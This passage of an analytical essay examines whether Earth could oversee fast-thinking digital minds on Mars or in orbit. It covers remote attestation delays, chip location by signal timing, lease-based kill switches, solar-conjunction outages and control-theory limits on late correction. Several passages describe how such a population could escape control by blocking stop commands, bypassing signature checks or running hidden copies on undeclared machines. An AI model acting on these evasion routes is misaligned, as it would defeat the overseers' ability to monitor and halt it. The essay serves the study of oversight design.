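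With timestamps, Earth doesn't have to send a request before each report. The computer signs the time along with the measurements and sends the report unprompted. Earth could then receive a new report every second, though each would still be 12 minutes old. This requires a clock that the computer's own software cannot alter, and Birkholz and colleagues note that many protected environments have no clock of their own.

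The third method uses epoch identifiers, numbers that a central source broadcasts at intervals and each computer copies into its reports. If Earth broadcast them, an identifier would be 24 minutes old by the time it came back from Mars, so this method would give no fresher evidence than a nonce.

A nonce also shows only that the signature is recent. The signed measurements may be much older, since a computer can take them at start-up and store them until someone requests a report. If the computer on Mars started up one clock day ago and has measured nothing since, a mind at s = 1,000 has had 2.7 subjective years to change things.

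### When a correct verdict comes too late

Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied the same problem at a road junction. An emergency vehicle asks a roadside computer for a green light. A verifier checks the roadside computer's software at regular intervals, because a tampered-with computer could grant any request. The researchers asked whether the latest verdict is still good enough to act on when the vehicle arrives.

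The vehicle and the junction existed only in a driving simulator, but the attestation hardware was real. Nikou and colleagues required that the software be intact, the evidence fresh and the decision in time. They counted evidence as stale if its age exceeded the time the vehicle needed to reach the junction. Whenever the system refused, they recorded which requirement had failed, whereas most systems treat attestation as simply pass or fail.

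The study covered 60 combinations of distance (20 to 150 metres), speed (50 to 110 kilometres per hour) and age of evidence. A simulation that ignored attestation would have allowed the green light in all 60. When the verifier checked the roadside computer every two seconds, the verdict was usable in 46. When it checked every ten seconds, the longest interval its settings allowed, the verdict was usable in only 24. Every refusal was for stale evidence. This is partly a result of the design, since the freshness rule would also have classed any late decision as stale. But none of the 50 decisions timed on an uncongested network would have been late. The slowest took 624 milliseconds, and the tightest case allowed 654.

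The shortest distance at which a vehicle can make its request and still get a usable answer is

d = v(L + φT)

where v is its speed, L the time the decision takes, T the interval between checks and φ the fraction of that interval that has already passed. L was 0.56 seconds or less in 95 per cent of the trials. At 110 kilometres per hour, the vehicle needs 17 metres if the evidence is brand new, 78 metres if it is two seconds old and 323 metres if it is ten seconds old.

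This was a pilot study of one junction, and the researchers calculated the age of the evidence rather than measuring it. The sum L + φT also applies to Mars. If an action there needs Earth's approval, the sum gives the age of the evidence when the approval takes effect, and L alone is at least 24 minutes. Checking every two seconds instead of every ten rescued 22 of the 60 cases at the junction, but on Mars it would save only eight seconds out of 24 minutes.

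Attestation could still be very useful to Earth for decisions about slow physical projects, such as launching a spacecraft or opening a mine, where 24 minutes hardly matters, but it would be far less useful for deciding what a mind at s = 1,000 may compute next.

### Measuring without waiting for Earth

The distant computer can go on measuring itself while the signals travel. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, proposed this for devices that nobody attends, and *SMARM+* (2026) still lists it among the current approaches. The device measures its memory on a schedule and stores each result as

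M = (t, H(memory), MAC(t, H(memory)))

where t is the time, H(memory) is the hash of the memory at that moment, and MAC is a code that nobody can compute without the device's secret key. The verifier collects the results when it likes. Malicious software could delete a stored result but could not forge one, so the verifier would notice that something was missing.

This suits a distant computer well. Earth would hear of any intrusion at least 12 minutes late, but it would receive a history that covered the whole time the signals were travelling. The device has to store enough results to cover any silence. Mars missions can lose contact for about two weeks when the Sun comes between the planets, so a device that takes one measurement every ten seconds would have to store about 121,000 results. A mind at s = 1,000 would do 38 years of thinking in that time.

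Earth has to trust the key, the measuring code and the clock. Software that could turn the clock back could replace the record of its presence with a clean one. The method also can't detect an intruder that arrives and leaves between two measurements, and a higher speedup gives the intruder more subjective time to do so. Ten seconds is 2.8 subjective hours at s = 1,000 and 116 subjective days at s = 1,000,000. Carpent and colleagues suggest that measuring at irregular intervals might help.

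*TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) describes TRAIN, a system that closes that gap with hardware that monitors the program memory. One version records the time of the last change where no software can alter the record. The other blocks every change except an authorised update. TRAIN also makes all the devices in a network measure themselves at almost the same moment. If the devices took turns, an intruder could infect one that had just passed while the next was still waiting, and the verifier would conclude that both were clean. A one-second gap between measurements would give a mind at s = 1,000 about 17 subjective minutes to do this. TRAIN runs on very small microcontrollers, and Frolikov and colleagues do not consider physical attacks.

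Protecting the program is not enough to establish what has happened to a mind that learns, because learning changes its data. After a year of life, an emulation would no longer match any value Earth had on file, even if nobody had touched it. To work out the correct value, Earth would have to rerun the whole year with the same inputs. Attestation therefore suits an AI model with fixed parameters much better than an emulation. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026), a study of software for mobile networks, reports a mild form of the same problem. Its prototype could check running programs with only milliseconds of overhead, but defining what an untampered program should look like while it runs was hard.

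Continuous measurement of running software is nevertheless in use on Earth. Linux has a component that measures files as the system uses them, and an open-source tool called Keylime lets a remote verifier keep checking the results. *PRA-TLS* (2026) reports that Ruffin and colleagues tested this combination and found that unexpected system updates set off false alarms and that five weaknesses let attackers escape detection. The measurements are also only as reliable as the operating system's kernel, which takes them. *PDRIMA* (2025) points out that later improvements to the Linux component still depend on the kernel in this way.

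False alarms would be much more troublesome at a distance. An engineer on Earth can look into one the same afternoon, but each question to a computer on Mars takes 24 minutes to answer, or 16.7 subjective days. A population that wrote its own software would either wait that long for Earth to approve each update or set off alarms continually.

Another way to avoid the wait is to let the machines check one another. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 protocols for checking groups of devices. Most rely on a central verifier or on a trusted component inside each device. In nine, neighbouring devices check one another, and a few others use a jury or seek a consensus across the group. Any device that checks others may itself have been compromised by an attacker. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated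 Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) analyses this risk for the control units in a car, where a compromised unit that escapes detection can falsely report a sound one as compromised.

These protocols are designed for attackers who have reached only some of the devices, which may be the wrong assumption for digital minds. If a population consisted of copies of one mind, all the checkers might want the same thing, and Earth could learn very little from their agreement. An independent verifier stationed beside the machines would provide better evidence, but it would also need some power over them. On the test platform that Nikou and colleagues built, the verifier ran on the same roadside computer it was judging, and they concede that a hijacked computer could have ignored a bad verdict on itself.

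### Locating a machine by the timing of its signals

Signal delay can also be evidence of where a machine is. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) traces the idea, known as distance bounding, to a 1994 protocol by Brands and Chaum. The verifier sends a challenge, times the answer and accepts it only if the round trip took no longer than

2d/c + t

where d is the greatest distance allowed and t is the time the machine needs to work out its answer. *Quantum-Safe Identity Verification using Relativistic Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (2025) uses the same limit. If t is accurate, a machine that answers in time must be within d, because no signal could have gone farther and come back. A fast mind has almost no advantage here, since it can save only some of the time t.

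A slow answer does not prove that a machine is far away, because whoever runs it can add delay but never remove it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, therefore call timing "one-sided evidence". They tested how well timing could locate rented AI chips. In one test with 30 reference points, the tightest limit was a circle with a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and they ruled out 9 of 11 false locations. With 168 usable probes around the world, they placed a different chip within 44 kilometres of the data centre it was supposed to be in and ruled out all 11.

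An accomplice near the verifier could answer on behalf of a machine elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay guard against this by tying each answer to tiny timing differences unique to one chip. A secret key can also guard against this, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that location checks would be much more trustworthy if chips had stronger physical protection for that key.

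Loose timing is another weakness. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) calculate that each millisecond of slack in the time limit can hide about 100 kilometres of optical fibre. (In space, where signals travel faster than in glass, it would hide 150.) They propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package and renewing the chip's permission to run each time it passes the timing check. In their simulations of this design, honest answers varied by only 2.6 milliseconds, and the verifier rejected every answer that came through a relay 300 kilometres away.

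Practical interest in this comes from chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks for exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

Timing a computer's answers from Earth would do little to confirm that it is on Mars. An answer after 24 minutes proves that the computer is within 216 million kilometres of Earth, but a computer on the Moon could produce the same result by waiting. Timing the answers at close range would require a trusted satellite orbiting Mars. The satellite's results would reach Earth 12 minutes late, but the delay would matter much less for checking the computer's location than for checking its software, because a building full of computers cannot move far in 12 minutes, however fast the minds inside it think.

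### Tampering and inspection in space

All these methods depend on a secret key and unaltered hardware, and someone with physical access to a machine can defeat such protections. Distance makes this harder for outsiders. In *SpaceTEE*, Michalevsky (2017) proposed putting secure computers into small satellites because even a government would struggle to reach one. Countries had tested weapons that could destroy a satellite, but none that could capture it. The satellite would create its secret key only after launch, and its owner would watch public tracking data for anything that came close. Each satellite would cost an estimated $170,000 or so. Engineers are still proposing security services in orbit, as in *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (2026).

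The same distance keeps the owner from inspecting the hardware. If someone tampered with the satellite before launch, nobody could open it afterwards to check. Michalevsky suggested measuring its moment of inertia on the ground and comparing this with how it rotated in orbit, since extra or altered parts would change the result. The test is ingenious for a ten-centimetre cube but would hardly work for a data centre on Mars.

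SpaceTEE also assumes that the attacker is on Earth. A population of digital minds with robots to repair its machines would have physical access to its own chips, with no outsider watching. Inspectors from Earth would take months to arrive, which would be centuries of subjective time for a mind at s = 1,000.

### What no report shows

Attestation covers only the machines that take part in it. Rajaraman and colleagues describe how AI chips smuggled to China "reported nothing" and US investigators pieced together the smuggling from shipping and payment records months or years later.

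*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that regulators could use supply-chain bottlenecks to ensure that all new chips carried security features. They would have to find existing chips through self-reporting, intelligence work and whistleblowers, which is less reliable. A distant population that made its own chips would not depend on Earth's supply chain. It could run one set of machines that matched Earth's list and another that nobody on Earth knew about. Since a digital mind is data, a copy could run on the undeclared machines while the original stayed unaltered on the declared ones. Waste heat might reveal the undeclared machines if Earth had an infrared telescope close enough to compare the heat with what the declared machines should produce.

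A flawless report also cannot show that the attested mind will behave well. Birkholz and colleagues write of verifying that a system is in a good state "(for some value of 'good')", and in practice a good state is one on the verifier's list. An approved mind that had bad aims from the beginning, or a fault that its testers missed, would pass every check.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system for AI agents on supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. This is closer to what a supervisor wants to know. But somebody has to set the limits in advance, which is difficult for a mind that may do years of unforeseen work between instructions. Supervisors on Earth would also still not learn of a breach on Mars until 8.3 subjective days after it happened.

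## Could Earth switch off a distant population of minds?

Earth could switch off a distant population of minds only while the hardware there still accepted commands from Earth. Even then, the command would arrive late. On Mars, a population running at s = 1,000 would experience days or weeks of subjective time between doing something that alarmed its supervisors and being shut down, and one running at s = 1,000,000 would experience at least a decade.

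Engineers could build the kill switch so that the machines run either until a stop command arrives or only while they hold a lease, a signed permission that expires unless Earth renews it.

### How long the minds would run on

Suppose a population does something that ought to make Earth stop it, and people on Earth take a time t to decide. If the machines obey the stop command at once, the population runs on for as long as it would have waited for Earth to answer a question:

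s × (2d/c + t)

Under a lease, Earth stops sending renewals instead of sending an order. The renewals already on their way are beyond recall, and the last of them arrives just before a stop command would have. If r is the time left on the lease at that moment, the population runs on for

s × (2d/c + t + r)

Since r is never negative, a lease is never faster than a command that the machines obey. The table gives the run-on at s = 1,000, assuming, only for illustration, that people take an hour to decide.

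| Place | Obeyed stop command | Lease with 1 minute left | Lease with 14 days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 41.7 days | 42.4 days | 38.4 years |
| Mars, 12 light-minutes away | 58.3 days | 59.0 days | 38.5 years |
| Neptune, at its farthest | 403 days | 404 days | 39.4 years |

At s = 1,000,000 every figure is a thousand times larger, and the population on Mars would run for another 160 subjective years after Earth sent a command that it obeyed. A short lease adds very little time at any of these distances, but a long one adds far more than the signal delay does.

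### When a lease is worth having

A lease is useful only if someone might block or ignore a stop command. A population that wanted to escape Earth's control could turn its antenna away, or its software could discard the command before it reached the processors. The machines would then keep running unless they were on a lease, which would stop them when it expired.

If the population cuts the link at the moment it misbehaves, the minds stop when their current lease expires, even if nobody on Earth has noticed. The round-trip delay therefore doesn't affect how long they keep running. If the lease has one minute left, they have about 17 subjective hours at a speedup of s = 1,000.

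The minds could not avoid a shutdown by saving up old renewals, because each one carries its own expiry time, and they could not forge new ones without Earth's secret key. They would have to alter the circuit that checks the signature or slow down its clock. Earth could make slowing the clock useless by having each renewal grant a number of operations, which the chip can count, instead of a length of time.

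None of these measures helps against a population that can repair or make its own chips. It could bypass the signature check as easily as disconnect a stop receiver, and its new chips would have no kill switch unless it chose to install one.

### Why a lease can be shorter than the signal delay

A lease for chips on Mars can be shorter than the round-trip signal time of up to 44 minutes, because Earth can send renewals in a steady stream without waiting for any signal from Mars. The lease would have to last at least as long as the round trip only if the chips had to request each renewal and wait for the answer. With Mars 12 light-minutes away, Earth could send a renewal every ten seconds, each valid for one minute from the time it was due to arrive. About 72 renewals would be in transit at any moment, and the lease would never have more than a minute left.

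Earth could still make the stream depend on good behaviour by stopping it whenever the latest attestation report was bad or missing. That report would be 12 minutes old, but any stop command would rely on evidence just as old.

The lease must be long enough to survive an occasional lost message. Suppose that one renewal in a hundred is lost at random. With a 20-second lease, two losses in a row would stop the population by mistake about once a day. A 60-second lease would lapse only after six losses in a row, or about once in 300,000 years. But real faults tend to come in runs. A broken antenna loses every renewal until someone repairs it, so the length of the lease depends on how long Earth is willing to let the minds run without a renewal.

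If a transmitter sends renewals automatically, whether or not anyone is watching, the lease protects against a broken link but not against inattentive supervisors. Requiring an official to sign a renewal in person once a day would deal with that, but the lease would then have to last about a day, or 2.7 subjective years at s = 1,000.

### Losing contact behind the Sun

The longest regular silence comes at solar conjunction, about every 26 months, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars. *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter?* (2019), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), explains that hot gas from the Sun's outer atmosphere can corrupt radio signals, so engineers stop sending commands in case a spacecraft acts on a garbled one. In 2019 they stopped for ten days. JPL's *NASA’s Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023) describes a two-week pause.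 At the latest conjunction, NASA expected no contact with any of its Mars missions for 18 days, from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026.

To keep minds at s = 1,000 running through a two-week conjunction, Earth would have to grant them a lease of 38 subjective years beforehand, and it could not revoke the lease for most of that time.

How long the silence lasts depends on the kind of signal. *Lagrange-Based Options for Relay Satellites to Eliminate Earth-Mars Communications Outages* (Howard and Seibert) lists the outages expected at the six conjunctions between 2030 and 2040.

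| Link | Expected outage | In subjective time at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | 60–78 days | 164–214 years |
| X-band radio (about 8 GHz) | 17–24 days | 47–64 years |
| Ka-band radio (about 32 GHz) | 0–8 days | 0–21 years |

Their claim that the links with the most bandwidth are affected most is true of lasers, but the faster of the two radio bands in their forecast does better than the slower one. A renewal is only a few hundred bits long, so Earth could send it by whichever link was working.

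Leases also avoid much of the danger that makes JPL's engineers stop sending commands. The chip discards any garbled renewal that fails the signature check, so Earth could keep repeating the message through the noise until one copy arrived intact. The silence would then shrink towards the period when the Sun blocks the signal completely. According to JPL, Mars was fully behind the Sun's disc for two days in 2023, which is still five and a half subjective years at s = 1,000.

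Even a conjunction may not block signals completely. Howard and Seibert report a theory among NASA engineers that one bit every three to six seconds might get "through the sun" by a kind of semaphore. (They put the total at 14 to 28 kilobytes a day, but their rate works out to kilobits.) A digital signature is commonly 512 bits long, so it would take 26 to 51 minutes to send. If the method worked, leases of an hour or two might keep a population running through the worst of a conjunction.

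A relay satellite is a more reliable solution. Howard and Seibert propose placing one at L4 or L5, the points of gravitational balance 60 degrees ahead of and behind a planet on its orbit. A single relay at either point, for Earth or for Mars, could always pass signals around the Sun. Routing signals through Earth's L4 or L5 adds about 11 minutes to the round trip at conjunction, or eight subjective days at s = 1,000. *Deep Space Relay Terminals for Mars Superior Conjunction* describes a fairly modest spacecraft with two 50-centimetre telescopes and two 75-centimetre radio dishes.

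Pénot and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Orbital Optimization of a Distributed Heliocentric Relay Network for Mars-Earth Communications*, acknowledge that one relay would prevent the outages but note that it would not raise the data rate. They propose a network that would need 25 to 100 Starship launches and carry an average of 146 to 852 megabits per second. A single relay would be enough for leases, but the larger network would matter to anyone who wanted to read the minds' thoughts.

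Equipment failures are unpredictable. When the latest conjunction began, engineers were already searching for a signal from MAVEN, a NASA orbiter at Mars, and NASA expected the conjunction to interfere with the search. A population that depended on one receiver would need a lease long enough to cover the whole repair if that receiver failed.

Instead of granting a long lease, Earth could let the population pause during conjunction. Two weeks in every 780 days is less than 2 per cent of its running time, a small loss if nothing urgent depends on the minds. Earth could also grant a fixed amount of thinking for the whole conjunction. One subjective year spread over two weeks would let the population run at an average of 26 times human speed.

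### Kill switches in use today

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio, requires every station in space to have "devices to ensure immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand". The rule, in ITU's *Article 22 Space services*, lets operators silence satellites that interfere with other radio users. It applies only to the transmitter. Cutting off transmissions would make a data centre that serves customers on Earth useless, but a self-contained population could keep running, and people on Earth could no longer see what it was doing.

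Compliance has been patchy. The ITU warned governments in *Cessation of emissions* (2003) that designers might not be systematically building in the required cut-off. The amateur-radio federation IARU (2019) advises making the cut-off work independently of every other system on board. This would be even more important for digital minds, because they would control any stop receiver that relied on their own computers.

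The American version of the rule, *Cessation of emissions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets operators use a ground command, a timer or a limited battery life. The ground command corresponds to a stop command, and the timer to a lease that nobody can renew. The closest equivalent to a limited battery would be a population's dependence on spare parts from Earth. Earth could shut the population down by refusing to send replacements, but only slowly. If 9 per cent of its chips failed each year, as Forethought assumes for orbital data centres, about half would still be working after seven years, or 7,000 subjective years at s = 1,000.

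Deep-space probes carry command-loss timers, which work almost like leases because they count down until a message from Earth resets them. If no message arrives in time, according to WordDisk's *Command Loss Timer Reset*, the spacecraft generally starts procedures to protect itself, and each Voyager probe has at least seven of these timers. They are meant to save the mission rather than end it. *Voyager 30 Year Plan* describes stored instructions that would keep a probe operating if it could no longer receive commands. After a receiver on Voyager 2 failed in 1978, engineers gave the probe a fallback plan that included automatic observations at Uranus, which it would not reach until 1986 (*Backup mission load*).

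The designers of a lease have to allow for minds that might have a motive to stop listening, whereas Voyager's engineers could assume that silence meant a fault. Both systems would count down the time since the last signal from Earth, but at zero Voyager switches to backup hardware to restore contact, while a lease would shut the minds down.

Some proposals for controlling AI chips on Earth, such as the 5G design by Rajaraman and colleagues, already include licences that expire. The expiring licences would also work on Mars.

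OpenAI has published the shortest halt time for a large AI system. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers and stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, gives the same figure. The system also halts the models if it goes down, so it combines a stop command with something close to a lease.

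Thirty-five seconds is much longer than the 2.6-second signal round trip to the Moon and much shorter than the 6 to 44 minutes for Mars. If Earth used the same system to halt minds on the Moon, most of the delay after a decision would come from the halting machinery, which engineers could improve, whereas on Mars nearly all of it would come from the distance. Even in the same building, a mind at s = 1,000 would have almost ten subjective hours between the decision and the halt, and one at s = 1,000,000 would have more than a year.

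### Is computing in space immune to kill switches?

In JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), the AI governance advocate Vishal Sharma argues that companies putting AI into orbit are creating a territory "immune to the 'kill-switches' of sovereign states". He is referring to SpaceX's plan for up to a million data-centre satellites, which he says regulators could not board to inspect and courts could not seize.

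The claim is wrong for the state that licenses the satellites. An order reaches low orbit almost at once, and the company that would send it has its staff, money and ground stations on Earth, where a court can reach them. Sharma himself writes that the launching state keeps jurisdiction over the hardware and has a duty under the Outer Space Treaty to supervise it. The ITU's rule also requires the satellites to carry a switch that stops their radio transmissions.

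Sharma has a point that other countries are in a weaker position. India could forbid ground stations on its territory and penalise customers there, but it could not make an American company switch off its computers. The same problem already exists with data centres in foreign countries, but orbit makes it somewhat worse because there is no host government to ask for help.

The licensing state would have difficulty enforcing a shutdown order if the company refused to obey. It could try to shoot the satellites down, but there would be a million of them. A population on Mars that made its own chips and had no owner on Earth would be even harder to stop, because there would be nobody to fine or arrest. The order would reach Mars within 23 minutes, but the population could ignore it.

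### The cost of false alarms

A quick kill switch will sometimes stop a population that has done nothing wrong. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI says it expects teams to pause a job if nobody has shown within 30 minutes that a warning is false. With Mars 12 light-minutes away, a team on Earth would have time for only one round of questions to the machines before that deadline, and with Mars at its farthest, no answer would arrive in time.

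The team could pause the population first and ask afterwards. If the machines sent a report as they stopped, it would reach Earth 12 minutes later, and an order to restart would take another 12 minutes to arrive. In a false alarm, the population would therefore lose at least 24 minutes of running time, or 16.7 subjective days at s = 1,000. If the team asked first, a population that was misbehaving would run for an extra 24 minutes before it was paused.

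The choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. Let p be that probability, H the harm that a misbehaving population could do in 24 minutes, and V the value of the work that an innocent one would lose. Pausing first is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)V, which means when

p > V/(V + H)

If the harm would be 99 times the value of the lost work, Earth should pause the population whenever the alarm has more than a 1 per cent chance of being real.

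V is small if the minds are doing research that can wait, but it could be enormous if they are running a reactor or keeping people alive. Howard and Seibert warn that a break in communications with a human crew on Mars could let minor disturbances become major ones. A paused population would be worse off, because nobody would be awake to notice the disturbance. Sharma expects lunar settlements to depend on AI in orbit to regulate their oxygen, and in that case a false alarm that stopped the AI could kill the settlers. Before anyone relied on the kill switch, engineers would have to install simple automatic controllers to take over such jobs whenever the minds stopped.

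Frequent false alarms would also weaken the system over time. Supervisors would be tempted to lengthen the leases, and a population that kept losing weeks of work would have good reason to look for a way around them.

### Pausing and deleting

Nobody knows whether digital minds would have moral standing, that is, whether what happened to them would matter for their own sake. If they did, it would make a great difference whether a kill switch paused or deleted them.

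A pause stores the mind's complete state, so the mind can later resume where it left off. The closest human parallel is a general anaesthetic. A pause can still do harm, particularly if only some minds are paused. If a mind at s = 1,000 stopped for an hour while its friends kept running, it would find them six weeks older. Pausing everyone together avoids this.

Deletion destroys the mind's memories and whatever future it would have had. If death is bad for people because it takes away the life they would otherwise have lived, deletion is bad for the same reason for a digital mind, which might have had thousands of subjective years ahead of it. A backup reduces the loss, but at s = 1,000, a copy made yesterday is already 2.7 subjective years out of date.

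A badly designed switch could erase recent experience by accident, because cutting the power destroys everything that has happened since the machines last saved their state. A mind at s = 1,000 would lose up to 17 subjective hours if the machines save once a minute, and up to six subjective weeks if they save once an hour. An orderly halt that saves everything first would avoid this, but it would take longer, and a dangerous population could use the extra time.

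Supervisors might also want to restore the population to its state before the trouble began, which would erase the whole run-on. The population on Mars that obeyed a stop command would lose 58 subjective days, something like amnesia. If the trouble began at the start of a two-week conjunction, the population would lose more than 38 subjective years. Some of the erased minds might have come into existence during that time, and they would have no earlier state to return to.

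Uncertainty about the minds' moral standing is a strong reason to build kill switches that only pause them. If people later learned that they had been wrong, they could restart a paused mind but could not recover a deleted one. There is also no hurry to delete a mind that has already stopped, so the decision to delete it could go through a separate and much slower process.

The argument has limits. A paused mind remains dangerous as long as someone might restart it, and someone has to maintain the storage. A permanent pause also deprives a mind of as much as deletion does, so a population that expected one would have nearly as strong a motive to resist. A promise to review every pause by a fixed date might weaken that motive, if the population believed it.

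Another risk of leases is that they can lapse without anyone deciding to end them. If a war or other disaster permanently ended transmissions from Earth, every population on a lease would stop, with nobody to restart it. A gentler design, modeled on the command-loss timer, would slow the minds to human speed when a lease lapsed instead of stopping them. They would then experience a two-week conjunction as two weeks, and a population that never heard from Earth again could live on. It might use the time to remove the limit, but it would have to work at human speed.

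## Can people on Earth notice and correct a problem in time?

Most supervision consists of corrections less drastic than stopping every mind. Someone notices that a project is going wrong or that a harmful idea is spreading, and tells those involved to change course. Whether people on Earth could do this for a distant population depends on how much a problem grows before the correction arrives.

The oversight loop is the full cycle of observing, reporting, deciding, sending an order and having it take effect. Let τ be the clock time that one loop takes, which is at least the round-trip delay plus the time people spend deciding. If a deviation grows at a rate p, in proportion to its own size, then during one loop it grows by a factor of

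e^(pτ)

For digital minds, the growth rate p may depend on the speedup s. A deviation that grows at a rate q in subjective time grows at p = sq in clock time, so a thousandfold speedup multiplies the exponent by a thousand.

### A worked example

Suppose a mistaken idea passes from mind to mind and the number of believers doubles every subjective day. At s = 1,000, that is every 86.4 seconds of clock time. A signal takes 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and in that time the number of believers grows by 2 per cent. With Mars 12 light-minutes away, the round trip takes 24 minutes, which is long enough for nearly 17 doublings, or about 100,000-fold growth. In a settlement of 100,000 minds, an idea that only one of them held when the report left for Earth would have reached everyone by the time the correction arrived, even if Earth answered at once.

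This result depends almost entirely on the assumed doubling time, as the table shows for the same settlement on Mars.

| Doubling time (subjective) | Growth in one 24-minute loop |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 100,000-fold |
| 1 week | 5-fold |
| 30 days | 47% |
| 1 year | 3% |

Nobody knows which row is realistic, or whether one row would fit every kind of problem. A deviation that doubled once a subjective year would be manageable from Earth. Some deviations would shrink without help from Earth, because fast-thinking minds can also notice their own mistakes quickly. For those deviations, p is negative and the delay does no harm.

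The formula also leaves out problems that happen in a single step. A mind that copies itself onto a machine Earth doesn't know about needs to do so only once, and no later instruction will undo it. Earth's chance of stopping such an act depends on whether the mind can complete it within one loop.

### How a late correction can make things worse

Engineers face the same problem in aircraft and robots. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) explains it with the example of a person balancing a stick upright on one hand. A small tilt grows by itself, so the person has to keep moving the hand to stay under the stick. The hand typically moves about 0.3 seconds after the person sees a tilt.

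Leong and Doyle measure the difficulty of the task with the complementary sensitivity function, T. At each frequency, T is the factor by which an error in what the person sees is amplified in the stick's movement. They prove that the peak of T is at least e^(pτ), whatever rule the person uses to move their hand.

The proof treats T as a function of a complex-valued frequency. Any controller that keeps the stick up must make T equal to 1 at the frequency p. The delay contributes a factor of e^(−pτ) there, so the rest of T must equal e^(pτ). By the maximum modulus principle, a theorem of complex analysis, the peak size of the rest of T over ordinary frequencies must be at least e^(pτ). At those frequencies, a delay changes when a signal arrives but not how large it is, so the peak of T must also be at least e^(pτ).

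Small errors in the reports sent to a supervisor on Earth can therefore do as much damage as the original problem. If the supervisor's picture of the settlement on Mars is slightly wrong, the corrections will be slightly wrong too. In the worst case, they would push the settlement off course by at least 100,000 times the original error. Leong and Doyle also argue that growing oscillations are unavoidable as an unstable system becomes harder to control. A supervisor would overcorrect in one direction and then in the other.

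It also matters what the supervisor watches. When people balance a stick while looking at a point low on it, that point can seem still although the stick is moving. In Leong and Doyle's model, this multiplies the lower bound by

|(p + q₀)/(p − q₀)|

where q₀ depends on the point they watch. If q₀ is twice p, the bound triples, and if q₀ is only 10 per cent above p, the bound is 21 times higher. A supervisor who judged a population by the number of complaints it sent could be misled in a similar way, if the minds complained less as matters got worse.

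In the lecture *Feedback Fundamentals*, the control engineer Karl Johan Åström (2020) says that a practical design for balancing an inverted pendulum needs pτ below 0.33, where p is the rate at which a deviation grows and τ is the delay. A deviation then grows by less than 39 per cent during one delay. He calculates that a person with a nervous delay of 0.07 seconds could reliably balance a pendulum longer than half a metre, and that a camera system with a delay of 0.02 seconds could manage one of four centimetres. *Limitations for SISO systems*, a set of course notes on systems with one input and one output, leads to a slightly looser limit. An unstable system needs a controller whose bandwidth, or speed of response, is above 2p, but the delay keeps the bandwidth below 1/τ, so pτ must be less than 0.5.

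These limits include a safety margin. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a stick with an effective length of one metre has a pτ of about 0.95, and people can balance such sticks, though with a visible wobble. The Mars example has a pτ of 11.6, and removing any plausible margin would not raise the limits that far.

The mathematics describes linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, and a society of minds is surely not linear. Growth would level off once everybody believed the idea, and the minds might resist or anticipate the correction. The theorem gives the right order of magnitude for small deviations in a single measured quantity, but it can't predict how a political dispute on Mars would go.

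### How little information Earth would need

Bandwidth is a much smaller obstacle than delay, at least in theory. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, studied a deviation X that changes from one step to the next as

Xₙ₊₁ = aXₙ + Zₙ − Uₙ

At each step, the deviation is multiplied by a factor a, a random disturbance is added, and the controller subtracts a correction. The controller never sees the deviation itself and receives only one of M possible messages per step. Kostina and colleagues proved that the smallest M that lets the controller keep the deviation bounded on average is the whole-number part of a, plus one. If the deviation less than doubles at each step, two possible messages, or one bit per step, are enough.

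Their method uses most of the bits to report whether the deviation is above or below the target, and an occasional bit to report whether the deviation is still within its expected range. If it is outside that range, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the deviation again. The result also holds with a fixed delay, and when a small fraction of the messages is lost.

Controlling a deviation that grows continuously at rate p requires a data rate of at least p/ln 2 bits per second. This follows from the data-rate theorem, which *Exploiting timing information in event-triggered stabilization of linear systems with disturbances* (2018) summarises as setting the minimum equal to the sum of a system's unstable growth rates. According to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014), nothing else about the system affects this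 minimum.

The formula requires one bit each time a deviation doubles. To track the mistaken idea on Mars, Earth would need one bit every 86 seconds at s = 1,000 and about 12 bits per second at s = 1,000,000. Tracking a million unrelated deviations at s = 1,000 would take about 12 kilobits per second, a small fraction of the 200 kilobits per second that one mind's recorded reasoning would take up at that speed.

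But a bounded deviation can still be large. After a 24-minute delay, the bound could be 100,000 times the size of the original disturbance. Someone also has to know which quantity to measure and measure it honestly. Much of the work of oversight is finding the one bit that matters among the 200 kilobits, and the theorem assumes this has already been done.

Earth could save more bandwidth by having the machines report only when something crosses a threshold, because the timing of an alarm, or the lack of one, is also information. *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016) analyses how this advantage disappears when messages arrive after an unpredictable delay with a known upper limit. If the limit is short enough, any data rate above zero is enough. Once the limit passes a critical value, the required rate rises, and when the limit reaches 1/p, the saving is gone.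 Beyond 1/p, according to *Time-triggering versus event-triggering control over communication channels* (2017), the sensor has to send data faster than the basic theorem requires.

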